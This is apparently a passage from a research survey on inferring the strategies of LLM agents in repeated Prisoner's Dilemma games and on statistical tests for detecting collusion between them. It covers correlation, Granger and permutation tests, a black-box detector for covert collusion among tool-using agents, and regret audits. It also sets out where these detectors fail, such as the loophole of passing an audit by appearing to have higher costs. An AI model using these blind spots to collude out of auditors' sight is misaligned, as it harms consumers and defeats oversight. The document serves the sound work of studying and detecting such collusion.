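The most transparent method compares each of an agent's moves with the move a rule would have prescribed given the actual history of play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, use it to test for always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. A rule matches only if it prescribes every move the agent made. Their program reports every matching rule, so it returns three for ten rounds of mutual cooperation. They argue that this is correct because no method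 could tell those three rules apart using only those moves.

For traces that no rule fits perfectly, they count deviations. The number of deviations from rule k is

d_k = number of rounds in which the agent's move differs from the one rule k prescribes.

In the earlier example, where the other player defects only in round 4, suppose the agent defects only in round 5. Its moves match tit-for-tat exactly. They deviate once from always cooperate, in round 5, and once from win-stay lose-shift, which prescribes another defection in round 6.

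The number of deviations from grim trigger depends on which version of the strategy is used. Its vector prescribes defection in round 6, but because both players cooperated in that round, it then prescribes cooperation again, so the agent deviates once. Under the original rule, which is to defect for ever after the first defection, the agent deviates five times. The two versions prescribe the same moves only as long as the agent makes no mistakes.

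Under exact matching, a tit-for-tat player that slips once in ten rounds matches no rule, although most analysts would still call it tit-for-tat.

### Likelihood with an error rate

A statistical model can allow for such slips. Suppose an agent follows one rule but plays the opposite of the prescribed move with probability ε in each round, independently of earlier slips. A trace of N rounds with d deviations from the rule then has the likelihood

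L = εᵈ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

Each additional deviation divides a rule's likelihood by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when the error rate ε is 5% and 4 when it is 20%. At an error rate of 5%, tit-for-tat is 19 times as likely as always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger to have produced the moves of the agent that retaliated once in round 5. If the four rules were considered equally probable beforehand, tit-for-tat now has a probability of 19/22, or 86%. At an error rate of 20%, that probability is only 4/7, or 57%, because the single retaliation could easily have been a slip.

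If a trace contains no defections, all four rules have the same likelihood, so the analyst's final probabilities equal her initial ones. Any confidence she has in one rule comes from those initial probabilities.

The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette extended this approach from single players to groups in their strategy frequency estimation method, which they developed for experiments with people. The analyst lists candidate rules and assumes that an unknown share φ_k of the group follows each rule k. She then looks for the shares and the error rate that maximise

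Σᵢ ln(Σₖ φₖLᵢₖ),

where Lᵢₖ is the likelihood of player i's moves under rule k. Nobody has to receive a definite label, because a player whose moves fit two rules contributes to the estimated share of both.

In an invented example, 100 agents each meet an opponent that defects only in round 4. Sixty cooperate throughout, and forty retaliate once, in round 5. With always cooperate and tit-for-tat as the only candidate strategies and ε fixed at 5%, the method estimates that 39% of the agents play tit-for-tat. The estimate is slightly below 40% because the method attributes a few of the retaliations to accidental defections by agents that always cooperate. If the opponent had never defected, every split between the two strategies would have had the same likelihood, so the method could not have been used to estimate how many agents played each.

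The method needs either many players or long games. Fontana and co-authors used it on language models in games of 100 rounds. According to Leon and colleagues, the models' opponents moved at random with varying degrees of hostility. Such opponents are useful because they defect after every kind of outcome and so expose the whole vector.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic play

The remaining method trains a classifier to identify the strategy behind a sequence of moves. Researchers create the training examples by writing simple programs that follow known strategies and adding random errors to their moves. They then apply the classifier to the moves of language models, whose strategies are unknown.

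Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used this approach on ten-round games from FAIRGAME, a framework in which language models play games. They generated training data for four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), with error rates of 0% or 5%. Each element of a sequence combined the previous outcome with the agent's current move. Their best classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, and it was about 94% accurate at an error rate of 5%.

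The researchers kept only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Among the remaining games, they found different profiles for different models:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31.7% always cooperate and 29.6% win-stay lose-shift
- Llama 3.1 405B: 46.5% win-stay lose-shift
- GPT-4o: 34.1% win-stay lose-shift, 26.4% always cooperate and 10.2% always defect
- Mistral Large: between 19.7% and 29.9% for each of the four strategies

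These shares are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers also used fixed rules to add every other strategy that fitted a game, and counted each one separately. A game of unbroken cooperation could add to the shares of tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift as well as always cooperate, even though the agent never had a reason to retaliate. The paper also contradicts itself. Llama's most common strategy is win-stay lose-shift according to the results, but according to the conclusion the model frequently defaults to always defecting. Unconditional defection is most common in Arabic according to the main text, but in English according to an appendix.

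Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study that handles ambiguity better. It covered 12,000 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model, and varied the model, the language, the size of the payoffs and whether the prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish. They first checked which of four rules exactly matched an agent's moves. If only one matched, it became the label. If several matched, an LSTM chose among them, and if none did, the LSTM chose among all four.

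They trained this LSTM on sequences with error rates of zero and 5% and tested it on new sequences, including some with error rates above 5%.

| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error rates of 0 and 5%, as in training | 98.5% |
| Error rate of 10% | 93.6% |
| Error rate of 20% | 81.1% |

The figures measure how well the LSTM recognises simple programs playing against random opponents. If a random opponent chooses each move by coin toss, the chance that it never defects in the first nine rounds is only 1 in 512, so nearly every test sequence contains some provocation. Two language models may play each other without either one defecting. In 28.5% of the study's 24,000 records, each containing one agent's ten moves, the agent cooperated in every round.

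Huynh and colleagues also report how each label came about, which shows how little the accuracy figures say about real agents:

| Label | Records | Only this rule fitted | Several rules fitted | No rule fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Always defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

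Across all labels, about 60% of the records matched no rule. Almost every label of tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift means only that the LSTM rated the play as more like that strategy than like the other three. When several rules fitted, the LSTM nearly always labelled the play "always cooperate". It would therefore probably label two perfect tit-for-tat players who never defected as unconditional cooperators, and an investigator looking for agents ready to punish would miss them.

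The number of deviations varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from their nearest rule in slightly more than two rounds out of ten. This corresponds to the highest error rate in the tests, and at that rate the LSTM was wrong about a fifth of the time. Huynh and colleagues consider the labels for these two models the weakest evidence in the paper. They conclude that ten rounds can show that a model's play resembles a strategy but cannot establish that the model is following it.

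Some of the deviations may not be errors. An earlier version of the paper, with three older models that were told the number of rounds, found more defection in rounds 9 and 10 than in earlier rounds in most conditions. A memory-one rule ignores the round number, so a deliberate defection at the end counts as an error. In the same version, the researchers fitted a model that allowed agents to change strategy during a game, and it detected at least one change in 20% of the records.

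### Higher stakes and fewer defectors

Once every record has a label, researchers can study how the mix of strategies responds to a change in the game. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by a factor λ between 0.01 and 1,000. They presented the payoffs as penalties, with 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating against a defector. Multiplying by λ does not change the incentives. For example, λ cancels out of the condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

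For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen in a population of 100 simple agents that imitate one another. Each follows one of the four strategies and sometimes compares its payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βλΔ)),

where Δ is the other agent's advantage before scaling and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly agents respond to it. When λ is tiny, the probability stays near one half and strategies spread almost at random. When λ is large, agents nearly always copy whoever earned more, and strategies that defectors can exploit disappear. At an error rate of 5%, the long-run share of always defect rises from 27% at λ = 0.01 to 61% at λ = 1 and practically 100% at λ = 100. It also rose overall in all 80 combinations of population size, response strength and error rate that they tried.

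The language models moved the other way on average. Across the five models in the main analysis, the share of records labelled always defect fell from 43.6% at the smallest payoffs to 28.3% at the largest. But the average conceals large differences:

| Model | Cooperation at λ = 0.01 | Cooperation at λ = 1,000 | "Always defect" at λ = 0.01 | "Always defect" at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% | 8.8% |
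| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 65.3% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 68.2% | 13.2% | 19.0% |

Grok and GPT account for most of the rise in cooperation. Claude cooperated as much at the largest payoffs as at the smallest, and Qwen and Gemini cooperated somewhat less. The claim that language models cooperate more when more is at stake therefore fits the average but not most of the models.

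The cause is also uncertain. The paper's earlier version attributed the rise to alignment training and to human-like reasoning that models had learned from text. The later version offers several explanations, including the possibility that models process small decimals differently, and does not choose between them. The effect was already present in the first round, when an agent had seen only its instructions. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 percentage points across the payoff scales, so much of the change cannot have been a reaction to the other player. The imitation model does not contradict the results, because it describes which strategies survive when agents copy successful ones, and the language models were not copying anyone.

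An investigator cannot measure a model's usual mix of strategies once and use it as a baseline everywhere, because the mix is not fixed. A pricing agent, for example, may look more cooperative after someone changes the units.

### A checklist in place of a classifier

Leon and colleagues used a simpler procedure that anyone can check by hand. They ran 160 sessions of 15 rounds in which small open models, each playing one of 20 characters, faced an opponent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The players talked in Portuguese before each round, then chose "split" or "steal", with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program checked each player against an ordered list of conditions and assigned the label for the first one met. Four of the conditions use match rates, where a match rate is the share of a player's moves after the first that match what a given strategy would have prescribed.

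| Order | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always split | Always split |
| 2 | Always stole | Always steal |
| 3 | Opened with split and, after some theft by the opponent, only stole | Grim trigger |
| 4 | Tit-for-tat match at least 75%, opened with split, retaliation at least 70%, forgiveness at least 20% | Generous tit-for-tat |
| 5 | As 4, without the forgiveness condition | Tit-for-tat |
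| 6 | As 5, but opened with steal | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
| 7 | Win-stay lose-shift match at least 75% | Win-stay lose-shift |
| 8 | Split in at least 70% of rounds | Mostly cooperative |
| 9 | Split in at most 30% of rounds | Mostly defective |
| 10 | Anything else | Mixed |

Both players split in about 74% of the rounds. Two of the four models, phi4 and Ministral 3:3b, were labelled "always split" in most of their sessions, while the other two, both Gemma models, showed more variety. The program checks for unbroken cooperation first, so it gives the label "always split" to any player who never stole, even one playing tit-for-tat against an opponent who never stole. Readers can't tell from the label that other strategies fitted the moves equally well.

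The thresholds can also produce odd labels. Suppose the opponent always splits and the agent steals once, in round 8, for no reason. Of the agent's 14 moves after round 1, 12 (86%) match win-stay lose-shift. If its undefined retaliation rate counts as failing the tit-for-tat conditions, the program labels it win-stay lose-shift. But the two mismatches are the only informative moves in the game. A true win-stay lose-shift player would not have stolen in round 8, and if it had, it would have kept stealing after that success.

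The grim-trigger condition, as printed, is even looser. If the opponent steals in the last round, there is no later move to break the condition, so any agent that opened with a split and stole at least once, but not after every theft, counts as a grim-trigger player. An investigator could fix this by requiring several rounds of stealing after the trigger, and could address the first problem by scoring only the moves on which the candidate strategies disagree.

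### From a strategy label to collusion

A reliable label for an agent's strategy would help to show whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an analyst can calculate how patient a rival must be for defection to bring no gain. A rival always gains by defecting against an agent that always cooperates, but against a grim-trigger player it gains only if its discount factor δ is below 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, a rival that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains unless 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

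Win-stay lose-shift also punishes defection, but too weakly. A rival that defects twice in a row earns 5 and then 1, after which the agent cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as profitable for the rival only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5 + δ, or δ ≥ 1, so defecting is more profitable for any rival that discounts the future at all. This agent would have a 100% retaliation rate after CD and still fail to deter undercutting, so it would not meet Harrington's requirement that the penalty be severe enough.

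Huynh and colleagues (2026) also tested more directly whether agents react to one another. They calculated two contrasts from the four probabilities:

- reciprocity = [(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]/2, the effect of the partner's last move
- persistence = [(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]/2, the effect of the agent's own last move

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, but all five models had higher persistence than reciprocity. The gap was small for Claude and very large for Qwen, whose reciprocity was negative. This suggests that much of the cooperation in these games depended little on punishment.

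A weakness of this evidence is that the researchers pooled agents with cooperative and selfish instructions when estimating the probabilities. Pooling an agent that always cooperates with one that always defects gives a combined vector of (1, 1, 0, 0) and a persistence of 1, although neither agent responds to past moves. Some of the persistence may come from this pooling, particularly in Qwen, where about 60% of the records consisted of one move repeated ten times.

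A label is even weaker evidence of what an agent is trying to do. A classifier that chooses among four strategies has no label for an agent that has misunderstood the game. Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds when prompted to be cooperative and in 80% when prompted to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the prompt's story about two prisoners left unclear whether "cooperative" meant helping one's partner or the police. In the 2025 study, they suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly tried to maximise its penalties when it played in Vietnamese and the penalties were small.

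A strategy label describes how one agent treats another. Like the trace, it omits anyone else who loses as a result. A program that has learned to keep prices high may play tit-for-tat, and so may a model whose developer trained it to cooperate.

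## Which statistics of play have been proposed as signs of collusion?

An analyst can look for collusion without first identifying each agent's strategy. She calculates a single statistic from the action trace and checks whether it is higher than independent play would produce. Researchers have proposed statistics that measure how much the agents earn, how strongly their moves depend on one another, and how much each agent gives up by not making its best reply.

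### Outcome measures

The simplest outcome measure is the mutual-cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate:

mutual-cooperation rate = n_CC / N.

The share of rounds in which both players cooperate is 100% for two booksellers who always keep their prices high and 0% for two who always undercut. But this rate does not detect players who profit together without ever cooperating in the same round.

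The collusion index measures profit instead. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, take it from a 2020 study of Q-learning by Calvano and co-authors:

Δ = (mean profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit).

An index Δ of 0 means that firms earn what they would in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 1 in that equilibrium and 3 at the joint maximum, so Δ = (mean payoff − 1)/2.

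Suppose one player defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles every round. They never cooperate at the same time, so their mutual-cooperation rate is 0. But each alternately earns 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, so their collusion index is (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75.

Turn-taking can also last between selfish players. A player whose turn it is to cooperate earns alternating payoffs of 0 and 5, starting with 0, which are worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). If refusing leads to permanent mutual defection, refusing is worth 1/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 5δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/4. Steady cooperation under the same threat requires δ ≥ 1/2, so players who are too impatient for steady cooperation may still be able to take turns.

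The collusion index detects turn-taking but has a blind spot of its own, because it averages over the players:

| Pair | Mean payoffs | Mutual-cooperation rate | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 100% | 1 |
| They take turns defecting | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0% | 0.75 |
| One always defects, the other always cooperates | 5 and 0 | 0% | 0.75 |
| Each tosses a coin in every round | 2.25 and 2.25 | 25% | 0.625 |
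| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | 0% | 0 |

A pair in which one player exploits the other gets the same index as a pair that takes turns. Calculating the index separately for each player distinguishes the two pairs, since the exploiter scores 2 and the victim −0.5. Separate scores do not rule out the coin-tossers, who ignore each other and still score 0.625 each. A high index therefore shows that agents earned more than the competitive benchmark, but not that they coordinated to do so.

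The index also depends on two benchmarks that an auditor probably does not have, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out. If she believes the competitive profit is 1.5 when it is 1, firms that earn 2 on average will score 0.33 instead of 0.5. The index also does not rise linearly with prices. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's simplest market, with two sellers and three possible prices, a price halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price gives an index of 0.70.

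A low index can also be misleading. In this market, 101 pairs of strategies form a Nash equilibrium at some discount factor. Twenty-eight of them had an index of 0, but 27 of those 28 included a grim trigger. Sellers using those 27 pairs would have stayed at a higher price if they had started there, but the largest group of starting points led to the competitive price.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn avoid the benchmarks by proposing statistics based on a map of how the sellers' programs would respond in every situation. Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the correlations between their three main statistics and the collusion index were between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. An auditor must query the programs to draw this map, because a record of prices shows only one path through it.

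### Dependence measures

An analyst who knows neither benchmark can still check whether the agents' moves are related. According to *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020), earlier studies of auctions with known collusion found that bids were less aggressive and more strongly correlated.

To calculate a correlation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, she counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. If the players cooperate in shares p and q of the rounds, and both cooperate in a share c, the correlation is

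r = (c − pq) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

Consider three pairs in which each player cooperates in exactly half the rounds:

| Moves in each round | Correlation | Mean payoff | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | +1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| Always opposite | −1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Each player cooperates 50% of the time in every case, so an analyst can't tell the cases apart from cooperation rates alone. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about auctions in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. Bidders can lower the seller's revenue by changing only how their bids move together, and no test that compares one bidder's prices with a competitive benchmark can detect this. In the table, the pair with the highest payoff has a correlation of −1, so an analyst who searched only for positive correlations would miss it.

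Mutual information avoids the problem of the sign. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is in bits. It is 0 for the pair with unrelated moves and 1 for both of the others.

Mutual information can be measured between variables from different rounds to look for signs that one agent reacts to the other. In the invented 100-round game used earlier to estimate a strategy, the agent cooperated 67 out of 74 times after the opponent cooperated, and 5 out of 25 times after the opponent defected. The mutual information between the opponent's last move and the agent's next one is 0.33 bits. The uncertainty about the agent's next move is 0.85 bits when the opponent's last move is unknown, so knowing that move removes more than a third of the uncertainty.

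Part of this dependence might come from the agent's own habits. Granger causality takes these into account by asking whether one agent's past improves a prediction of another's next move that already uses the other's own past. In the same game, a linear prediction from the agent's own previous move leaves a total squared error of 18. Adding the opponent's previous move reduces it to 9.93. The test statistic compares the improvement with the error that remains:

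F = (18 − 9.93) / (9.93/96) ≈ 78,

where 96 is the number of moves minus the three coefficients in the prediction. Anything above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level, so the opponent's moves clearly help to predict the agent's.

*Faithful yet Collusive* uses this test to map which pricing agents respond to which, with up to five past rounds in the prediction. With three firms, it runs six tests, one for each direction in which one firm could influence another. If the firms were independent, six separate tests at the 5% level would still have about a 26% chance of finding at least one link.

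### Permutation tests

In a short game, even unrelated moves have some mutual information by chance. A permutation test estimates how much. The analyst shuffles one player's moves, recalculates the mutual information and repeats this, for example, 999 times. If 4 of the shuffled values are at least as high as the value from the actual game, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

Shuffling also destroys patterns within each player's own moves, which can make independent players look connected. Suppose one bookseller switches permanently from low to high prices after round 50 of 100, and another does so after round 60 for unrelated reasons. Their prices match in 90 rounds, and random shuffling practically never produces a correlation that high. If the analyst instead shifts the second seller's whole sequence forward by a random number of rounds, moving the rounds pushed past the end to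 the beginning, 11 of the 100 possible shifts give a correlation at least as high. The p-value is then 0.11, which is weak evidence of a connection.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of comparison in a task where language models guess numbers that should add up to a target. Shuffling the guesses breaks their link to particular agents, while shifting them in time preserves each agent's own pattern but disrupts its alignment with the others. Coordination is the goal of this task, so a significant result is desirable.

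None of these tests can detect a perfectly stable cartel. If both players cooperate in every round, the correlation is undefined (0/0), the mutual information is 0, and adding the opponent's past moves cannot improve a prediction that is already perfect.

### A detector for agents with tools

Language-model agents that use tools leave more than a list of moves, and Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for such traces. It is a black-box method, meaning that the monitor sees messages, tool calls and timing but not the inside of anyone's model. Its main statistic is the mutual information, across repeated runs, between what an agent does and an outcome worth coordinating on, such as who wins an auction. A permutation test then shuffles the agents' identities and measures how unusual the real pairing is:

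z = (real value − mean of shuffled values) / standard deviation of shuffled values.

A classifier combines these statistics with other features, such as the timing of actions, into a single score. The analyst scores control runs without collusion and sets the threshold so that only a share α of them exceed it. Ghanem plans to use α values of 1% and 0.1%. Guaranteeing the 0.1% rate requires about a thousand control runs.

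How well the detector works is unknown. Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as illustrative placeholders that measurements must later replace, so the paper contains no measured recall or false-positive rate. It does prove an upper limit that applies to every detector using the same traces:

recall ≤ α + d,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that colluding and innocent agents give to any set of traces. With α = 1% and d = 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of colluding cases. Between tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators who never defect, d is 0, so any detector flags both pairs equally often.

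The identity test also wrongly assumes that innocent agents are interchangeable. A supplier with lower costs will win more auctions than its rivals without colluding, and shuffling the names would make its success look suspicious.

### Shared causes

Agents that never react to each other can still make correlated choices because something else influences them both. Suppose two booksellers' programs read the same news about demand, and the news is good half the time. Each program independently charges the high price with probability 0.9 after good news and 0.1 after bad news. Both prices are then high in 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 41% of rounds, compared with 25% if the prices were unrelated. The correlation is 0.64 and the mutual information is 0.32 bits, almost the same as in the invented game where one agent retaliated against the other.

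If two programs react to the same news but one gets it a round late, a Granger test will probably indicate that the earlier program's price drives the later one's. *Faithful yet Collusive* states that the test is valid only if no unobserved common cause drives both series. An analyst who has the news can remove the dependence in this example by comparing rounds with the same news, but she can only correct for causes she knows about.

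Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, because sellers may be responding to the same changes in demand. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so each may charge more on those days without colluding.

The same model can also be a shared cause. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. They then removed the part of each bid that features of the auctioned order could explain and correlated what remained. With the model's randomness setting, or temperature, at 0.3, they found the following correlations:

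| What the auditor takes into account | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

About half of the correlation between agents running on the same model disappears when the auditor is given more of what the agents saw. The remaining correlation is small, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.030 to 0.078, excludes zero. It ranges from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers. At the other four temperatures, the interval for the strictest auditor includes zero, although the correlation fell significantly overall as the temperature rose. The experiment is therefore evidence that sharing a model has an effect under some settings, but it does not establish how common or large that effect is.

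A permutation test cannot solve this problem because it compares the agents with independent agents, and honest agents may not be independent. Xu and colleagues show this with 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which specialist bidders compete to have their version of the next block of transactions accepted. Many pairs of bidders were so strongly correlated that a screen would need a correlation threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which related pairs the researchers excluded, to keep its false-positive rate at 5%. That threshold is 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require.

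More data did not help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of rounds thirtyfold for 55 pairs with long shared records, the 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but that of the real ones fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. Some of the most similar bidders were a single operator using several identities, which is legal. The researchers could not verify that all the remaining pairs were innocent, so the true threshold for honest bidders may be lower. They conclude that public data are better suited to counting a market's independent decision-makers than to proving a conspiracy. These bidders do not run on language models, so the figures cannot be used to set a threshold for a market of AI agents.

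Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, proposes splitting the mutual information between agents' moves at different times into parts, to tell collusion from benign teamwork. The split may show what kind of dependence exists, but it cannot distinguish the booksellers from the programs sharing a network connection if both pairs make the same moves.

### Regret

Regret measures do not ask whether agents move together. They ask whether each agent made the most of the situation it faced. An agent's best-in-hindsight regret is how much more it would have earned by making one fixed move throughout, given the moves its opponent actually made:

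best-in-hindsight regret = max over moves a of Σ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the agent's and the opponent's moves in round t and u is the agent's payoff.

Over 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent earns 300. It would have earned 500 by always defecting against the same opponent moves, so its regret is 200. Over 100 rounds of mutual defection, it earns 100, which is more than the 0 it would have earned by always cooperating, so its regret is 0.

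Calibrated regret allows a more flexible comparison. Instead of one fixed move, the alternative is a replacement rule σ that gives a substitute for each move the agent made:

calibrated regret = max over rules σ of Σ [u(σ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

One rule might be "whenever you charged 10 dollars, charge 9, and leave your other prices alone". In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two kinds of regret are always equal, because defecting is the best replacement for every move. Both come to

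regret = 2n_CC + n_CD,

since an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two players who take turns exploiting each other for 100 rounds each have a regret of 50, so regret detects turn-taking too. But a player who always cooperates with a constant defector has a regret of 100, while the defector has none. A regret test would flag the victim and clear the exploiter, because it measures whether an agent made its best replies and not whether it gained.

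Best-in-hindsight regret and calibrated regret differ when an agent knows something that affects its best reply. Hartline, Long and Zhang give the example of two sellers whose products cost them 0.1 and 0.2 and whose buyers value each product at between 0 and 1. The lower-cost seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. She charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as her rival. No single price for all buyers would earn her more, so she has no best-in-hindsight regret. But she is holding back from undercutting her rival. She would earn more by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60 and keeping the other at 0.30, so her calibrated regret is positive.

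### The calibrated-regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang audit pricing algorithms using calibrated regret. They consider a seller non-collusive if her prices are close to her best reply to the market, whatever her rivals do. If every seller's average calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator could privately recommend a price to each seller, and none would gain by ignoring it. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two players who keep cooperating cannot both bring their average regret down to zero.

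The audit has five steps:

1. **Collect the data.** For each round, the seller records the price she posted, the sales she made at that price, and the probabilities with which her algorithm chose among all possible prices. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' prices. She needs only a range for the seller's costs, not the exact figure.
2. **Estimate sales at other prices.** The auditor divides the sales at each posted price by the probability of posting it and counts zero for every other price in that round. Averaged over many rounds, this gives the right answer for each price.
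3. **Calculate the regret.** For each price, she finds the replacement that would have earned the most, then adds up the gains and divides by the number of rounds.
4. **Give the seller the benefit of the doubt.** She repeats the calculation for every cost in the range and keeps the lowest regret.
5. **Apply the threshold.** She adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the level of regret the auditor is willing to accept.

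The estimate in step 2 also works for payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent defects at random with probability 0.1 against an opponent that always cooperates. In 100 rounds it will defect about 10 times and earn 5 points each time, for a total of 50. Dividing by 0.1 gives 500 points, or 5 per round, which is what constant defection would have earned. Its 90 cooperative rounds earn 270 points, and dividing by 0.9 gives 300, or 3 per round. The average regret from cooperating in 90% of rounds is therefore 0.9 × (5 − 3) = 1.8, which the auditor can calculate without seeing any of the opponent's moves.

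With enough data, a seller whose true average regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range fails with the same probability. There is no guarantee for anyone in between. The number of rounds that suffices is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price and m the smallest probability with which the algorithm posts any price. Even with only two prices, a highest price of 1, r = 0.1, α = 5% and m = 10%, this comes to about 490,000 rounds. If the algorithm tries its less favoured price only 1% of the time, the number rises to about 41 million. The formula gives a sufficient number and not a minimum, but a ten-round experiment with language models is clearly far too short for such a guarantee.

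Hartline, Long and Zhang's original version also requires the algorithm to give every possible price some probability in every round. They show that a seller can modify a good algorithm to meet this requirement by occasionally choosing a price at random, which reduces profit slightly. But sellers may have good reasons never to post some prices. For example, they might always charge 2.99 instead of 3.00.

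Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove this requirement by changing step 2. For a price that the algorithm could not have posted in a given round, the auditor assumes the highest sales compatible with the data. Since buyers never buy more at a higher price, this is the sales estimate for the nearest lower price that the algorithm might have posted. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. The other steps and the form of the guarantee stay the same, but the audit now tests the regret calculated from these pessimistic assumptions. A seller who always charges the same high price will probably fail, because she has no evidence that a lower price would have earned her less.

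They also show that testing best-in-hindsight regret would not be enough, even if no seller had private information about buyers. In one market they construct, a seller can steer a rival's standard learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret. The sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret here, so at least one would fail the calibrated audit.

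### Passing by appearing to have higher costs

The benefit of the doubt in step 4 creates a loophole, which Hartline, Wang and Zhang found in their own simulations. They had two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 use a simple form of Q-learning for a million rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would have charged in the equilibrium with the highest payoffs.

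At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated her average regret at about 0.012, so she would fail with a threshold of 0.006. But if the auditor considers costs of up to 0.3 plausible, the estimate falls to about 0.003 and she passes, because a price of 0.60 is too high at a cost of 0.1 but reasonable at 0.3.

Both sellers' algorithms used the correct costs, yet arrived at prices that would look competitive if the product cost more to make. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry, since prices alone cannot be used to tell whether sellers are competing. Uncertainty about payoffs can have a large effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. An analyst who knew only that the temptation payoff was between 3 and 5 would have to assume 3, and 100 rounds of mutual cooperation would then carry no regret.

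### Does regret condemn harmless reciprocity?

Regret calculations hold the opponent's moves fixed, although in a repeated game the opponent may respond. An agent that cooperates for 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat player earns 300 and has a regret of 200, because it would have earned 500 by defecting throughout if the opponent had kept cooperating. But tit-for-tat would have defected from the second round on. The agent would have earned 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, a total of 104, which is 196 less than it earned by cooperating.

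Policy regret is an alternative that accounts for these responses. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned under a different fixed policy if the others had reacted to the change. The agent that cooperated with the tit-for-tat player has no policy regret relative to constant defection.

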